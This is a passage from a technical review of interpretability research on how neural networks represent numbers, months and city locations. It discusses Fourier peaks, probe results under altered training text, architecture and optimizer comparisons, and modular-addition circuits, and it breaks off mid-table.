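Resampling replaces every number with a random draw from the overall distribution of numbers in the text. The phrase might become "a 4-month contract with 200 days' notice". Each number stays as common as before but no longer has any connection to the words or numbers around it.

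Swapping keeps a document's words but replaces its numbers with a run of consecutive numbers from other documents. A sequence such as 10, 20, 30 stays together but might end up in a recipe or a football report. The model can still learn which numbers tend to follow which, but not what they usually describe.

Isolation leaves the text unchanged but divides each sequence into segments, with a limit on how many number tokens each can contain. The model can only use tokens from the same segment. With a limit of one, the model processes 12 near "month" and 30 near "days", but never 12 and 30 together.

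Shortening the context also leaves the text unchanged, but splits each 1,024-token sequence into separate windows of 2, 4, 8 or 64 tokens. In a two-token window, the model can learn only which token follows which.

| Training condition | Link to surrounding words | Link to other numbers | Kappa for the last digit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | Intact | Intact | 85.4 |
| At most eight numbers together | Within the segment | Up to eight numbers | 77.2 |
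| Context of 64 tokens | Within the window | Within the window | 72.0 |
| At most two numbers together | Within the segment | Up to two numbers | 53.0 |
| Context of 8 tokens | Within the window | Within the window | 51.7 |
| Context of 4 tokens | Within the window | Within the window | 47.4 |
| One number alone | Within the segment | None | 45.0 |
| Context of 2 tokens | One neighbour | One neighbour | 40.6 |
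| Numbers swapped | None | Order kept | 28.8 |
| Numbers resampled | None | None | Chance |

*Linear probes on the token embeddings of 0 to 999, from Fu and colleagues.*

A kappa of 85.4% means the probe gets the last digit right about 87% of the time. With swapped numbers, it is right about 36% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

### Why the peaks survive

The Fourier spectra hardly changed. All ten models had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10.

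None of the alterations changes how common each number is, and the raw counts already have these peaks. The embeddings probably come to reflect these frequencies because the model has to predict the next token. These networks use the same vectors to represent input tokens and to score candidates for the next token, so they can't predict well unless a number's vector reflects how common it is.

In resampled text, a model can learn only how often each number appears. It can't distinguish two equally common numbers, even if their last digits differ, so the classes overlap as they did in the raw counts. The model has a periodic signal that a linear probe can't use to separate the classes, as Theorem 1 allows.

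### Words and other numbers both contribute

Swapping removes the link between numbers and words, while isolating each number removes the link between numbers. In both cases, the probes scored above chance but far below those for the model trained on the original text. In their online summary, Fu and colleagues conclude that no single signal accounts for the whole result.

Each signal's contribution is harder to measure because the alterations overlap. Isolating numbers also shortens the context, especially in dates and tables, where numbers are only a few tokens apart. It also separates the pieces of longer numbers, such as 1969, which the tokenizer splits into 196 and 9. The lost links between numbers therefore can't account for the whole drop from 85.4% to 45.0%. Similarly, shortening the context removes other numbers along with distant words.

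The score of 40.6% with a context of only two tokens is surprisingly high. Fu and colleagues don't identify the words responsible, but ordinal endings are one possible clue. English uses "st" after 21, 31 and 41, "nd" after 22, 32 and 42, and "rd" after 23, 33 and 43. But these endings can't distinguish a final 7 from a final 8, because both take "th".

The alterations affected the scores for some remainders much less than for others. For odd and even numbers, kappa fell only from 96.1% to 85.9% when the model saw one number at a time. With the original text, kappa was 63.5% for remainders on division by 5, lower than for the last digit, even though the last digit determines that remainder. A linear probe for this remainder has to put numbers ending in 2 and 7 in the same class, and these are at opposite points on the circle of period 10. The probe therefore needs a clear circle of period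 5, which this model seems to have learned less well. For division by 3, 7 and 9, the scores stayed near chance.

Fu and colleagues report no repeated training runs for these conditions. Their scores are averages over 30 runs of the probe, which don't show how much the result would vary between networks with different random starting weights. The gap between 53.0% and 51.7% could easily be due to chance. The overall pattern is more trustworthy, because kappa rose with every increase in context length and every time more numbers were allowed together.

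The models are also small, and even the one trained on the original text scored well below the nearly perfect released models. The 45.0% score for isolated numbers is therefore not an upper limit. With much more text, the surrounding words alone might be enough to separate all ten digits.

### Learning addition afterwards

Fu and colleagues then tested whether the damage affected later learning. They continued training the models trained on the original and resampled texts, this time on 6-digit and 9-digit addition, and tracked accuracy on 5,000 problems. The model trained on the original text learned both tasks much faster.

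They interpret this as a sign that better number geometry could improve performance. But resampling removed far more from the text than the last digits. The resampled text had no numbers in a meaningful order and no correct sums, so a model trained on it may have learned little about the sizes of numbers or how people write calculations. A comparison with the swapped or isolated models would be more informative, because those models had partly separable classes and their training text kept some real relationships involving numbers.

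### Deleting the links between months

Karkada and colleagues removed a much smaller part of the evidence. They set every entry for a pair of months to zero in M*, their table of word associations from Wikipedia, as if months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. This changed 144 of the table's 625 million entries. They edited only the table, although they describe the test as removing all sentences in which two months appear together. Deleting those sentences from the text would also have changed the counts for every other word in them.

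The researchers then compressed the edited table into a vector of 1,000 numbers for each word. The months still formed a circle in calendar order. The dot products between the months' vectors also closely matched the original associations, which the researchers had deleted from the table.

The information came from the rest of the vocabulary. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and the opposite is true of "beach". A vector for "December" that fits its associations with hundreds of such words has to be near the vectors for other winter months.

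Storan and colleagues also recovered the circle from only the 144 entries for pairs of months, so the direct links between months are sufficient on their own. English text therefore contains the order of the months in at least two forms.

### Why compression restores the circle

The earlier example of four seasons shows how this works. Suppose that someone deletes all the associations among the seasons' names, including each name's association with itself, and adds H seasonal words for each season. These words keep the original associations with the names and with one another: 1 for the same season, 0.5 for neighbouring seasons and 0 for opposite ones. The circle, which had an eigenvalue of 1 in the original example, now splits into two patterns with eigenvalues

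λ = (H ± √(H² + 4H)) / 2

The pattern with the positive eigenvalue places the names and the seasonal words around the same circle. The pattern with the negative eigenvalue cancels the circle among the names, which is necessary to reproduce the zeros. Compression keeps the patterns with the largest eigenvalues, so it tends to keep the circle and drop the pattern that cancels it.

| Seasonal words per season | Eigenvalue of the circle | Eigenvalue of the correction | Share of the deleted circle restored |
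|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.62 | −0.62 | 45% |
| 10 | 10.92 | −0.92 | 85% |
| 100 | 100.99 | −0.99 | 98% |

Karkada and colleagues make the same argument for a large vocabulary using their model of seasonal words, in which the time of year is a hidden variable that affects which words appear together. If N words have peaks spread evenly over a year of length T, the wave that goes around k times a year has the eigenvalue

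μₖ ≈ (N/T) · ∫ K(t) cos(2πkt/T) dt

Here K(t) is the association between two words whose peaks are t apart, and the integral covers one year. The eigenvalues and the gaps between eigenvalues of different waves both grow in proportion to N.

No entry of M* exceeds 2 in absolute value, so by Weyl's theorem, deleting the 12-by-12 block of entries for the months can't move any eigenvalue by more than 24, however large the vocabulary is. The Davis–Kahan theorem limits how far the eigenvectors can rotate to roughly the size of the change divided by the gap between eigenvalues. This gap grows with N, so the eigenvectors hardly move when N is large.

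For a large enough vocabulary, the months would remain close to a circle even if the small change to the eigenvectors fell entirely on them, although they are only 12 of the N words. Each word's entry in an eigenvector shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, while the total change shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/N, so the change would be small compared with the months' positions.

The simple model assumes that season is the only thing connecting words. Karkada and colleagues extend it with yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a word is plural, and prove that the seasonal waves remain separate from the patterns for those attributes. The proof assumes that season and the other attributes affect co-occurrence independently, and that the vocabulary has a word for every combination of them. Real vocabularies don't meet these conditions exactly, so the Wikipedia experiment is better evidence that the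 circle survives in practice.

### Seasonal words and number words

Karkada and colleagues tested whether only seasonal words restore the circle, using small tables that contained just the months and a few helper words, again with no associations between months. Ten highly seasonal words were enough to put the months in the right order, but the 17 number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. This shows that the words' connection to the calendar matters, not just how many there are.

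The reconstruction was very good with the 100 most seasonal words. Its error fell in proportion to 1/√H, where H is now the total number of helper words, so quadrupling the number of words halved the error. Words chosen at random from the vocabulary also reduced the error, but more slowly.

The choice of seasonal words makes the test slightly circular. The researchers used the correct order of the months to choose them, scoring each word by how strongly its similarity to the months' vectors rose and fell over the calendar year. The experiment with the full vocabulary avoids this problem because the researchers didn't select words for it.

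The result also fits an earlier finding. Word vectors can solve analogies such as "king − queen + woman = man". As Karkada and colleagues note, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos showed in 2020 that these analogies still work after every sentence containing both words of a pair, such as "king" and "queen", is removed from the text.

### Why numbers may need more direct evidence

The closest equivalent for numbers is the model trained on one number at a time, which also had to rely on the surrounding words. Its kappa for the last digit fell by about half, while the months stayed arranged in a circle. These results aren't directly comparable, because kappa measures how well a probe sorts 1,000 numbers into ten classes, while the circle is an arrangement of 12 words.

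Numbers could still depend more on one another, because many ordinary words are associated with winter but few are associated with numbers ending in 7. Words such as "about" and "roughly" may separate round numbers from the rest, and ordinal endings separate a few more digits, but the finer distinctions probably come from numbers appearing together in lists, prices and measurements.

The argument from eigenvalue gaps is also weaker for numbers. Deleting the associations among 1,000 numbers could move an eigenvalue by as much as 2,000, compared with 24 for the months. These are only upper limits, but the one for numbers is too large for the theory to guarantee that the number geometry would survive.

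The studies also used different learners. Fu and colleagues trained a Transformer, whereas Karkada and colleagues tested the removal of links between months only in word vectors. Isolating the months in a Transformer's training text, as Fu and colleagues isolated numbers, would show whether a Transformer can also rebuild the circle from words such as "ski". The matching experiment for numbers would be to set the associations between them in M* to zero, compress the table and test whether a linear probe can still read the last digit.

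## What happens when the architecture or optimizer changes

Fu and colleagues also trained four network designs on the same 9.4 billion tokens, with the same tokenizer. The Fourier peaks appeared at periods 2, 5 and 10 in every network, but in one design, a linear probe for the last digit scored near chance.

### How each design carries information forward

A Transformer keeps a vector for every earlier token. In each layer, attention compares the current token with the earlier ones and copies information from the most relevant, so a word hundreds of tokens back can directly affect how the model represents a number.

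A recurrent network keeps a fixed-size running summary of the text, called its state. In a linear recurrent network, each new state is a weighted combination of the old state and the new token. In the Mamba family, the weights depend on the current token, so some tokens change the state a lot and others hardly at all (*Lost in State Space*, 2026). Fu and colleagues used Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet. Gated DeltaNet's weights also depend on the current token, and it partly erases old content before writing new content in the same place.

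An LSTM, a design from 1997, also has a fixed-size state. At each step, it uses the current token and its own previous output to compute gates, which are values between 0 and 1 that set how much of the state to keep, how much new information to add, and how much of the result to output. Because the gates depend on the previous output, the state changes nonlinearly from one token to the next.

### No fixed ranking among the three that succeed

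| Design | Parameters | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 320M | 85.4 | 72.1 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 318M | 77.8 | 69.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 316M | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| LSTM | 232M | Not tested | Near chance |

*Cohen's kappa, in percent, for linear probes that predict the last digit from the token embeddings of 0 to 999, from Fu and colleagues.*

Two of the three successful designs have no attention, so separable digits don't require it. The Transformer leads when trained with the Muon optimizer, but Mamba-2 beats it by 8 points when both are trained with AdamW.

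These gaps may partly reflect how quickly each network learns. When Fu and colleagues tracked the Transformer during training, its Fourier power and probe scores both rose smoothly, so a score depends on when training stops. Size doesn't seem to limit these networks, since GPT-2 has a kappa of 99.9% for the last digit with only 124 million parameters, fewer than half as many as this Transformer. Released Mamba models also have nearly perfect scores for remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10, so the gaps between designs for these remainders may close with more training.

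Small experiments can also miss differences between architectures. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports several that are nearly invisible in models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, but appear in larger training runs. The networks here are about a quarter of that size and were trained on a tenth as much text. Their agreement on periods 2, 5 and 10 fits what researchers have found in released models, but it is weaker evidence about remainders that small networks hardly learn, such as those after division by 3 or 7.

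### What the optimizer changes

AdamW adjusts each weight separately, based on the size of its recent gradients. Muon treats a whole weight matrix as a unit and evens out the size of the update across its directions. Switching from AdamW to Muon raised kappa by 13.3 points for the Transformer and 8.1 for Gated DeltaNet, but lowered it by 3.4 for Mamba-2. The Fourier spectra were nearly identical under both optimizers.

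The embeddings were trained in almost the same way in both conditions. In the Muon runs, Muon updated only the network's other weight matrices, while AdamW updated the embeddings at the same learning rate as in the AdamW runs. Most of the difference in the number vectors must therefore come from how the rest of the network developed. The learning rate for the other matrices was ten times higher under Muon, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the update rule.

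*Same Architecture, Different Capacity* (2026) provides further evidence that optimizers affect representations. It held the architecture fixed and found that the spread of variation across directions in a network's MLPs scales differently under AdamW and Muon. Muon's advantage was largest for tokens of medium frequency. Many three-digit numbers may fall into that range, but the paper did not examine numbers.

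Here too, Fu and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so the 3.4-point difference for Mamba-2 could be chance, and even the larger gaps are uncertain. The LSTM's failure is less likely to be chance, because all six networks with other designs succeeded and a second LSTM, with 4 layers instead of 12, also failed.

### Simple word vectors beat the LSTM

Fu and colleagues made two kinds of simple word vectors from the same text, one with word2vec and the other with positive pointwise mutual information (PPMI), the standard measure of word association with negative values set to zero. A probe for a number's last digit had a kappa of 29.3% on the word2vec vectors and 27.1% on the PPMI vectors, meaning it was right about 36% and 34% of the time.

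Even a simple method can therefore extract information about last digits from the text, but that information was not linearly readable from the LSTM's embeddings. The LSTM had more power at period 10 than the Transformer, yet its best ratio of between-class to within-class variation was about a hundred times smaller. Its spectrum closely resembled the spectrum of the raw counts of how often each number appears. Fu and colleagues suggest that the LSTM's embeddings encode little more than how common each number is. That is also all a Transformer could learn about numbers when the researchers replaced the numbers with random draws.

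Recurrence alone doesn't explain the failure, since Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. Rangamani (2025) found in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* that recurrent networks trained on modular addition, where only the remainder of the sum counts, solve it with a small set of waves. Recurrent networks can evidently use periodic features when a task requires them.

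The probes also read only the LSTM's embeddings. Its later layers might still compute a number's last digit, because language models can compute information that their embeddings don't show.

### Residual connections repair much of the damage

A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so information can pass through the layer unchanged. It also gives the training signal a more direct route back to the embeddings. Transformers and modern linear recurrent networks normally have these connections, but the original LSTM in this experiment did not.

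When Fu and colleagues added residual connections to the 12-layer LSTM, kappa rose from near chance to 85% for telling odd numbers from even ones and to 39% for identifying the last digit. With these connections, the LSTM gets the last digit right about 45% of the time, which is better than word2vec but well below the Transformer.

The condition number of the within-class variation fell from 8,569 to 1,048, so that variation is less able to obscure the differences between classes. The drop is consistent with the better scores, but it doesn't explain why residual connections changed the arrangement of the vectors.

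This is stronger evidence about architecture than the comparison between the LSTM and the Transformer, which differ in many ways. Both networks have 131 million embedding parameters, but the LSTM has only 101 million others, compared with the Transformer's 189 million. The LSTM was also the only design trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, and it had no normalization layers. Residual connections add no weights, so the LSTM's smaller size can't fully explain its failure. Size, dropout or the lack of normalization could still account for some of the remaining gap. The optimizer could too, because Fu and colleagues did not test an LSTM with Muon.

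The 4-layer LSTM did no better, so the main problem doesn't seem to be that the training signal faded on its way through 12 layers either. Residual connections may instead have helped the network learn faster in general. Fu and colleagues compared the designs after training on the same amount of text rather than at the same level of prediction accuracy, so they can't distinguish a design that arranges numbers poorly from one that is slower to learn language.

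Architecture can therefore determine whether a linear probe can separate the digits. It did not affect which periods had peaks, and those periods were already present in how often each number appears in the text.

### Positional encoding and tied embeddings

Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 had peaks at the same periods as the Transformer, even though they used no positional encoding. The Transformer in this experiment used rotary encoding, which represents the order of tokens by rotating vectors by an angle that depends on each token's position. Rotary encoding is built from sines and cosines, so without this comparison it would seem a likely source of the number circles.

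Positional encoding could affect how a network learns arithmetic. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained Transformers to add four numbers and write the digits of the answer in reverse order. Those with rotary encoding or another relative scheme learned the thousands digit first and had not learned the units digit after more than 2 million training steps. The experiment measured the networks' answers, so it doesn't show whether their number vectors changed.

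All the networks that Fu and colleagues trained have tied embeddings, meaning that the same vectors represent input tokens and score candidates for the next token. In *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space*, Lopardo, Harish and colleagues (2026) found that the scoring role shapes tied vectors more than the input role does. They compared two versions of OLMo-1B, one tied and one with separate input and output vectors. After they fitted the best linear map between the versions, the tied vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.72 with the separate output vectors, but only 0.53 with the separate input vectors. The two versions had somewhat different training data, but the researchers also showed that strengthening the training signal from the input side reduced the bias toward the output role.

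The number geometry in Fu and colleagues' networks may therefore come mostly from learning to predict numbers rather than from learning to process them as input. In the untied OLMo-1B, the input vectors had barely changed from their random starting values after 20 billion tokens, more than twice as much text as Fu and colleagues used. An untied version of their Transformer, trained under the same conditions, might have much weaker number geometry in its input embeddings.

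Tying the input and output embeddings isn't necessary in the long run. GPT-2 has tied embeddings and Llama-3-8B and DeepSeek-V3 have untied ones, but all three have nearly perfect scores for 2, 5 and 10. Tying also can't explain why OLMo 2 32B lacks the regular waves that Kadlčík and colleagues found in its smaller relatives, because Lopardo and colleagues report that all OLMo 2 models have untied embeddings.

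### Positions on a grid

The closest experiment on spatial geometry uses an artificial world. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained Transformers and recurrent networks, including LSTMs, on random walks on a square grid. Each token is a step left, right, up or down, and each walk must reach a set endpoint after 20 steps. The walker's position and the number of steps taken are all a network needs to predict the rest of a walk.

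Both kinds of network predicted the next step as well as mathematically possible. In the Transformers, the walker's coordinates were clearly readable immediately after the first attention block, and later layers converted them into probabilities for the next step. This arrangement was nearly the same whether the walks had one possible endpoint, two possible endpoints or obstacles. The recurrent networks must also have tracked the position, but they never represented it in a separate stage.

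The networks performed equally well, so a difference in how much they had learned can't explain this result, though it might explain the result for the LSTM trained on web text. But these networks had only one or two layers and four possible tokens, and the comparison was between hidden states rather than embeddings. The result shows that architecture can change how a network represents space, but not that it does so for the names of real cities.

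Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, varied a different part of the design. They divided a line into V equal intervals, gave each interval its own token, and trained small Transformers on points moving back and forth along the line. They then used a linear probe to read each interval's position from its embedding. With D training tokens, the unexplained variation was roughly

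1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · D^(−1.15) · V^(1.33)

Doubling the number of intervals multiplies the error by 2.5, and offsetting that takes about 2.2 times as much data. Adding embedding dimensions helped only up to about eight. In this experiment, the way the researchers divided positions into tokens mattered much more than the width of the network.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) recovered the latitude and longitude of Manhattan intersections from a trained Transformer with an R² of 0.988. The same design with random, untrained weights gave 0.534. A network's inputs and design can therefore make some geographic information recoverable without training, and comparisons of hidden states across architectures should measure how much.

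### Similarity across 43 language models

A broader survey found that architecture matters little for another kind of representation, that of linguistic features. In the 2026 version of *What Makes Two Language Models Think Alike?*, Jalouzot, Pallier and colleagues compared 43 models from ten families, including Transformers, Mamba models and the recurrent RWKV-7. They gave the models about 7,700 artificial sentences with relative clauses and measured how much each of 12 linguistic features, such as the type of clause, contributed to the distances between sentences in each layer.

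A model's release date was the best predictor of which other models it resembled, followed by its family. Architecture class added little predictive power beyond the other factors. For example, a middle layer of Pythia-6.9B, a Transformer, was much more similar to a layer of Mamba-790M than to one of Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B is also a Transformer and closer in size.

These results are compatible with the LSTM's failure because they concern grammar and vocabulary rather than numbers, dates or places, and none of the 43 models is an LSTM. Release date also reflects many things that changed together, including training text and design details. Broad labels such as "Transformer" predict little in the survey, but a smaller design choice, such as the use of residual connections, could still matter a great deal.

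### Months, years and places

No comparable experiment appears to exist for months, years or place names in ordinary text. Researchers have found the circle of months in word vectors and in several Transformers, but those models also differ in training text or objective. Fu and colleagues suggest testing whether days and months can also have a periodic signal without separable classes. They have released their trained models, so a first step would be to check whether the LSTM that failed on numbers puts the months in a circle. If its embeddings reflect only how common each word is, the months should be out of order.

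## What training on chosen tasks produces

Most of the networks compared so far learned from ordinary text, so the text remains a possible source of their geometry. Researchers can rule it out by training networks from random weights using only problems generated for the experiment. Any circle or map that appears must then come from the task, the network's design or the training procedure.

### Adding remainders by adding angles

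The classic example is modular addition, as on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 8 + 6 = 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. A network can solve such problems by adding angles on a circle, as Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed for language models. A full turn returns to the same angle, so the network needs no extra step to subtract 12.

This also works if the numbers go around the circle more than once. For remainders on division by p, place each number a at the angle 2πka/p, where k is a whole number from 1 to p − 1. Increasing a by p then adds exactly k full turns. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) writes each position as a complex number, which turns adding angles into multiplication:

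χ(a + b) = χ(a) · χ(b), where χ(a) = exp(2πika/p)

A network that uses these waves can represent the whole table of sums with a few shared patterns instead of memorizing every entry.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a one-layer Transformer does addition modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon fitted these pairs but failed on the rest until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%. Fu and colleagues found no such jump in their text-trained Transformer, whose peaks and probe scores rose smoothly. However, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the mechanism behind the jump in modular addition also forms gradually, before accuracy changes.

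The trained network relied on five waves, with k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Its attention and MLP layers multiplied the sines and cosines for a and b to get those for a + b. Each possible answer c then received a score close to

score(c) = Σ αₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), summed over the five values of k

Here αₖ is the weight of wave k. Every cosine equals 1 when c is the right answer. With a single wave, some wrong answer would score 0.998, so a small error could change which answer scores highest. With all five waves at equal weight, the right answer scores 5 and the highest-scoring wrong answer scores 2.59.

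This formula explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Fu and colleagues list this work among studies that inferred modular structure from Fourier spectra, an inference they consider unreliable. But Nanda and colleagues' main conclusion doesn't depend on the peaks in the spectrum alone, because they also tested the effect of removing waves. Removing the five waves reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

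### Why the frequencies vary

Nothing about the task favours those five waves. Multiplying every number by 14 and taking the remainder on division by 113 leaves the addition table correct, because a + b = c implies 14a + 14b = 14c. This relabelling turns the wave with k = 1 into the wave with k = 14. Since 113 is prime, a relabelling of this kind can turn any wave into any other. The choice of waves must therefore depend on something else, such as the random starting weights or which pairs are in the training data.

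In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained many small networks and found that they consistently used the same general algorithm, but the particular waves, their number and the order in which they appeared varied with the random seed and other settings. The researchers call this weak universality. Under strong universality, similarly trained networks would also share those details.

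Their algorithm also works on tasks with no circle, such as combining reorderings of five objects, where the order of the steps matters. Irreducible representations are the building blocks that Storan and colleagues applied to Bach's chords. For modular addition they are mostly circles, but for tasks with no circle the networks use larger ones.

The number of waves, and so the number of circles, also depends on the network. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) argues that a wide enough network with one hidden layer uses every frequency, with each neuron responding to one. For adding two numbers modulo 113, its formula requires 448 neurons. Nanda and colleagues' network had 512 neurons but used only five frequencies. The two results don't conflict, because that network was a Transformer trained with a strong penalty on large weights.

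Unlike these networks, language models trained on text use the same periods as one another, namely 2, 5 and 10. A general tendency to solve addition with circles can't explain why the periods match, so something in the models' training must favour those three.

### Two ways to use the same circle

Even networks with matching circles can use them differently. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some added the two angles, like the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Others averaged the two vectors, which gives the point halfway between them. With w = 2πk/59, that point is

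midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network only has to identify the line. The researchers call this method the "pizza" because the midpoints for each answer fall into a pair of opposite slices. They call the method of adding the angles the "clock".

The pizza method has trouble when a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the lines meet. The network compensates by using several circles, on which different pairs are opposite each other. It got 32.8% of sums right with only one circle and 100% with all six. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the network's scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

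The network's design influences which method it learns. The clock requires multiplication, which attention can provide, while the pizza requires only absolute values, which simple neurons compute easily. Zhong and colleagues blended ordinary attention with a version that gives every token the same weight. Networks with more ordinary attention were more likely to learn the clock than the pizza. Wider networks needed a larger share of ordinary attention to learn the clock.

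Networks can also learn the task without forming circles. Circular embeddings appeared in 34% of the one-layer networks that learned it perfectly, but in only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve. These percentages may be too low, because the test required each of the first four principal components to be almost a pure wave. Principal component analysis can mix two circles of similar size, and a network with such circles would fail the test.

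*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that the clock and pizza are versions of one more abstract algorithm. In a pizza network, it examined a group of neurons with frequency 15, whose wave repeats every 59/15, or about 3.93, numbers. A neuron in this group that responds strongly to one number also responds strongly to the numbers four above and four below it. Each group therefore narrows the answer down to roughly evenly spaced candidates, and groups with different spacings together pick out one. Clock networks do the same. This account is compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding that the underlying calculations differ, because it describes those calculations at a more general level.

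Other kinds of model also learn this solution. *Emergence in non-neural models* (2024) shows that kernel machines, which are not neural networks, can solve modular arithmetic with an equivalent algorithm. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained an image generator to draw the sum of two numbers shown as pictures. The network multiplied sines and cosines as the angle formulas require. These results make it less likely that the waves come from a peculiarity of Transformers.

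### Ordinary sums in chunks of three digits

Ordinary addition lacks the circular structure of modular addition, so Fu and colleagues tested whether training on it also produces separable residue classes. They trained Transformers of the same design as their text-trained one on sums alone, with two random seeds for each of the Muon and AdamW optimizers.

In one experiment, the tokenizer split numbers of up to nine digits into chunks of up to three digits. Under both optimizers, the number embeddings had the same sharp peaks, and linear probes recovered remainders on division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly. The same Transformer did worse when trained on text, with a kappa of 85.4% for the last digit despite seeing three times as many tokens. The researchers also trained a probe that projects each embedding onto a circle and reads the last digit from the angle, and it was right 84% of the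 time.

In the other experiment, no sum exceeded 999, so every number was a single token. The results now depended on the optimizer and the seed. With Muon, the peaks appeared at periods unrelated to base ten. With AdamW, one of two networks suddenly began to solve new problems after 1.5 to 2 billion tokens, and the other never did. Linear probes for remainders stayed near chance, and the circular probe identified the last digit only 11% of the time. One of these networks still learned to add, so separable digit classes can't be necessary for addition.

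Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to tokenization. When a sum is split into chunks, each output token is the remainder of a smaller sum on division by 1,000:

| | First chunk | Middle chunk | Last chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 412 | 650 | 937 |
| Second number | 105 | 480 | 248 |
| Carry from the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 518 | 1,131 | 1,185 |
| Output token | 518 | 131 | 185 |

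The general rule is

cᵢ = (aᵢ + bᵢ + γᵢ) mod 1000

aᵢ and bᵢ are matching chunks of the two numbers, cᵢ is the output token, and γᵢ is the carry, which is 0 or 1. The last chunk has no carry, so it is just addition modulo 1,000. The rule requires the chunks to line up from the right. Llama-3's tokenizer splits numbers from the left, so sums of numbers whose lengths aren't multiples of three would be less regular.

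With single tokens, nothing wraps around at 1,000. Fu and colleagues point out that the training problems would be the same if the task were addition modulo 1,111. The network can use other periods or rely on the sizes of the numbers.

This explains why splitting numbers might favour circles, but not why their periods are 2, 5 and 10. The researchers argue that addition modulo 1,000 creates power at the harmonics of 1,000, and therefore at the harmonics of its divisors. But with 1,000 embeddings, every nonzero frequency is a harmonic of 1,000. Power at some of these frequencies shows only that the embeddings differ from one another, and all of it could be at periods other than 2, 5 and 10.

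A better explanation may be that short periods are easier to learn. The table for addition modulo 1,000 has a million entries, while the table for last digits has only 100, so a network sees each entry in the smaller table far more often. Once it knows the last digit, it has to choose among only 100 output tokens instead of 1,000. But single-token addition offers the same shortcut, so the shortcut can't explain the contrast by itself. Wrapping around at 1,000 probably matters too, because it prevents the network from relying on size alone.

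The two experiments also differed in the number of distinct problems. Only about 500,000 different pairs have sums up to 999, and the networks were trained on each one roughly 1,000 times, which makes memorization easier. To separate the effect of tokenization from that of number length, Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition with two tokenizers. One split numbers into chunks of three digits, and the other gave most numbers a single token. Only the network with three-digit chunks developed separable classes and the peaks at 2, 5 and 10.

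This is stronger evidence for the effect of tokenization, but the single-token version needs up to a thousand times as many number tokens, so each one appears much less often in training. A more direct test would keep single tokens for 0 to 999 but make the sums wrap around at 1,000. If separable classes appeared, the wraparound rather than the splitting itself would be the cause.

### Bases 10, 15 and 16

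If the periods come from how people write numbers, they should change with the base. Fu and colleagues tested this by training networks on six-digit addition in three bases.

| Base | Remainders that linear probes recovered perfectly |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2, 5 and 10 |
| 15 | 3, 5 and 15 |
| 16 | None |

The results for bases 10 and 15 are good evidence that the number system determines the periods when a network learns from sums. They are also evidence against a built-in preference in Transformers for periods of 2 or 10.

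To explain the failure of base 16, the researchers turn to the Chinese Remainder Theorem. It states that if m and n have no common factor, the remainder on division by m × n corresponds to exactly one pair of remainders on division by m and n. For example, the last digit 7 corresponds to a remainder of 1 on division by 2 and a remainder of 2 on division by 5. A network could add 7 and 8 by handling each part separately:

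(1, 2) + (0, 3) = (1, 0)

The result is odd and divisible by 5, so its last digit is 5. The number 15 is also a product of two different primes, 3 and 5, but 16 is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2. Fu and colleagues conclude that training in base 16 puts too little pressure on a network to learn remainders for smaller divisors, such as the remainder after dividing by 2, which shows whether a number is odd.

The theorem alone doesn't support that conclusion. It implies that addition modulo 16 doesn't split into independent parts, but parity is still a simpler problem within it. In base 16, as in base 10, a sum is odd when exactly one of the two numbers is odd. A network that learned this rule would eliminate half of the possible last digits. It could then learn the sum's remainder when divided by 4, and then by 8, halving the options each time.

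Networks can also develop circles without such a split. Those trained to add modulo 59 or 113, which are both prime, often do. The base-16 network had peaks at seemingly arbitrary frequencies, so it may have found a similar solution. If so, the theorem could help explain why the other two networks preferred short periods, but something else would have to explain why the base-16 network didn't learn parity. It would also help to know how well this network could add, because a network that never learned the task would be unlikely to develop the geometry.

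Testing more bases would better test the explanation. If the theorem is the reason, networks should succeed in bases 12 and 14, which split into coprime factors (3 × 4 and 2 × 7), and fail in bases 8 and 9, which don't. If networks succeeded in base 9, something other than the theorem would have to explain the problem with base 16.

### A map built from geometry problems

Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, used a similar approach for places. The networks learned about 5,075 real cities, each identified by a random number instead of its name so that the label gave no clue to its location. The training data contained only geometry problems and their answers, such as the distance between city 865 and city 4879 on a flat map, and never included coordinates.

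Park trained small six-layer Transformers on seven types of problem. When a network learned only one type, the vectors for the cities formed a shape that depended on the task:

| Task | What the network has to work out | Shape of the cities' vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | How far apart two cities are | Threads |
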